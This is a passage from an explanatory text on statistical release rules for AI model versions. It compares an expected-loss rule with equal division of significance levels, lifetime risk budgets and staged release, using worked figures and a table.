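Rothman's demand to weigh the two errors leads to a different kind of rule. Let L be the cost of a false release divided by the cost of a false block. Kaur derives the rule that the developer should release a version if

(odds that it is unsafe before the test) × (likelihood ratio) ≤ 1/L,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result for an unsafe version divided by its probability for a safe one.

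Suppose one criterion is in doubt, one candidate in ten is unsafe, and unsafe versions give harmful answers 1% of the time, compared with 0.01% for safe ones. The odds that a candidate is unsafe are 1/9 before the test, and n harmless answers multiply them by (0.99/0.9999)^n. The table compares this rule with equal division, which requires 615 harmless answers, and gives losses in units of one false block.

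| Harmless answers, none harmful | Cost of a false release | Chance version is unsafe | Expected cost of releasing | Equal division | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 0.21% | 0.21 | Block | Release |
| 650 | 10,000 | 0.017% | 1.7 | Release | Block |

Blocking has an expected loss of almost 1 in both cases. Equal division is too strict for the milder harm and too lenient for the severe one, because its level depends on the number of versions and not on the damage. The expected-loss rule gives the same answer for version 1 and version 24 unless the developer has reason to change the initial odds.

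Choosing a significance level also involves an implicit judgement about the relative harm of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Viviano and colleagues cite a calculation that, under one standard decision rule, testing at 5% implies weighting wrong approvals 102 times as heavily as wrong rejections. At 1%, the ratio is 970.

The weakness of the expected-loss rule is that someone has to supply the initial odds. If the odds that a version is unsafe are 1 to 100, and a false release does 100 times as much harm as a false block, the rule allows release without any testing. A developer overconfident about a new training method could sincerely believe those odds. A significance level limits the chance that an unsafe version passes, however rare the developer thinks such versions are.

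The rule also compares only releasing with blocking, although the developer could keep testing. At a cost ratio of 100 (the first row of the table), 242 harmless answers are enough for release. Requiring only 242 from each of 24 versions would lead to 0.21 false releases on average, with an expected cost of 21. Requiring 615, as equal division does, would reduce this cost to 0.5 and add less than one false block. If prompts cost nothing, the best clean-sheet test would use about 700, so weighing losses can favour a stricter test than equal division does.

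A developer can also set a lifetime budget for harm. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected amount of harm over a stated period and bases a risk budget on that definition. If the developer in the example limited the expected loss from false releases over all 24 versions to the loss from one false block, each version would need 546 harmless answers for the milder harm and 1,004 for the severe one. Unlike equal division, this budget becomes stricter as the possible damage grows, but it still relies on the estimate that one candidate in ten is unsafe.

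Developers can reduce the loss from a mistake as well as its probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists staged release to limited groups and access through controlled online services as ways to reduce exposure to risk. Suppose releasing to a small group first cuts the loss a false release causes from 10,000 to 100. The version with 650 harmless answers, which the expected-loss rule blocked from full release, could then go to that group while the developer tests it further. This works only if the developer can contain the harm and withdraw the version, which is impossible once it has published the model's weights.
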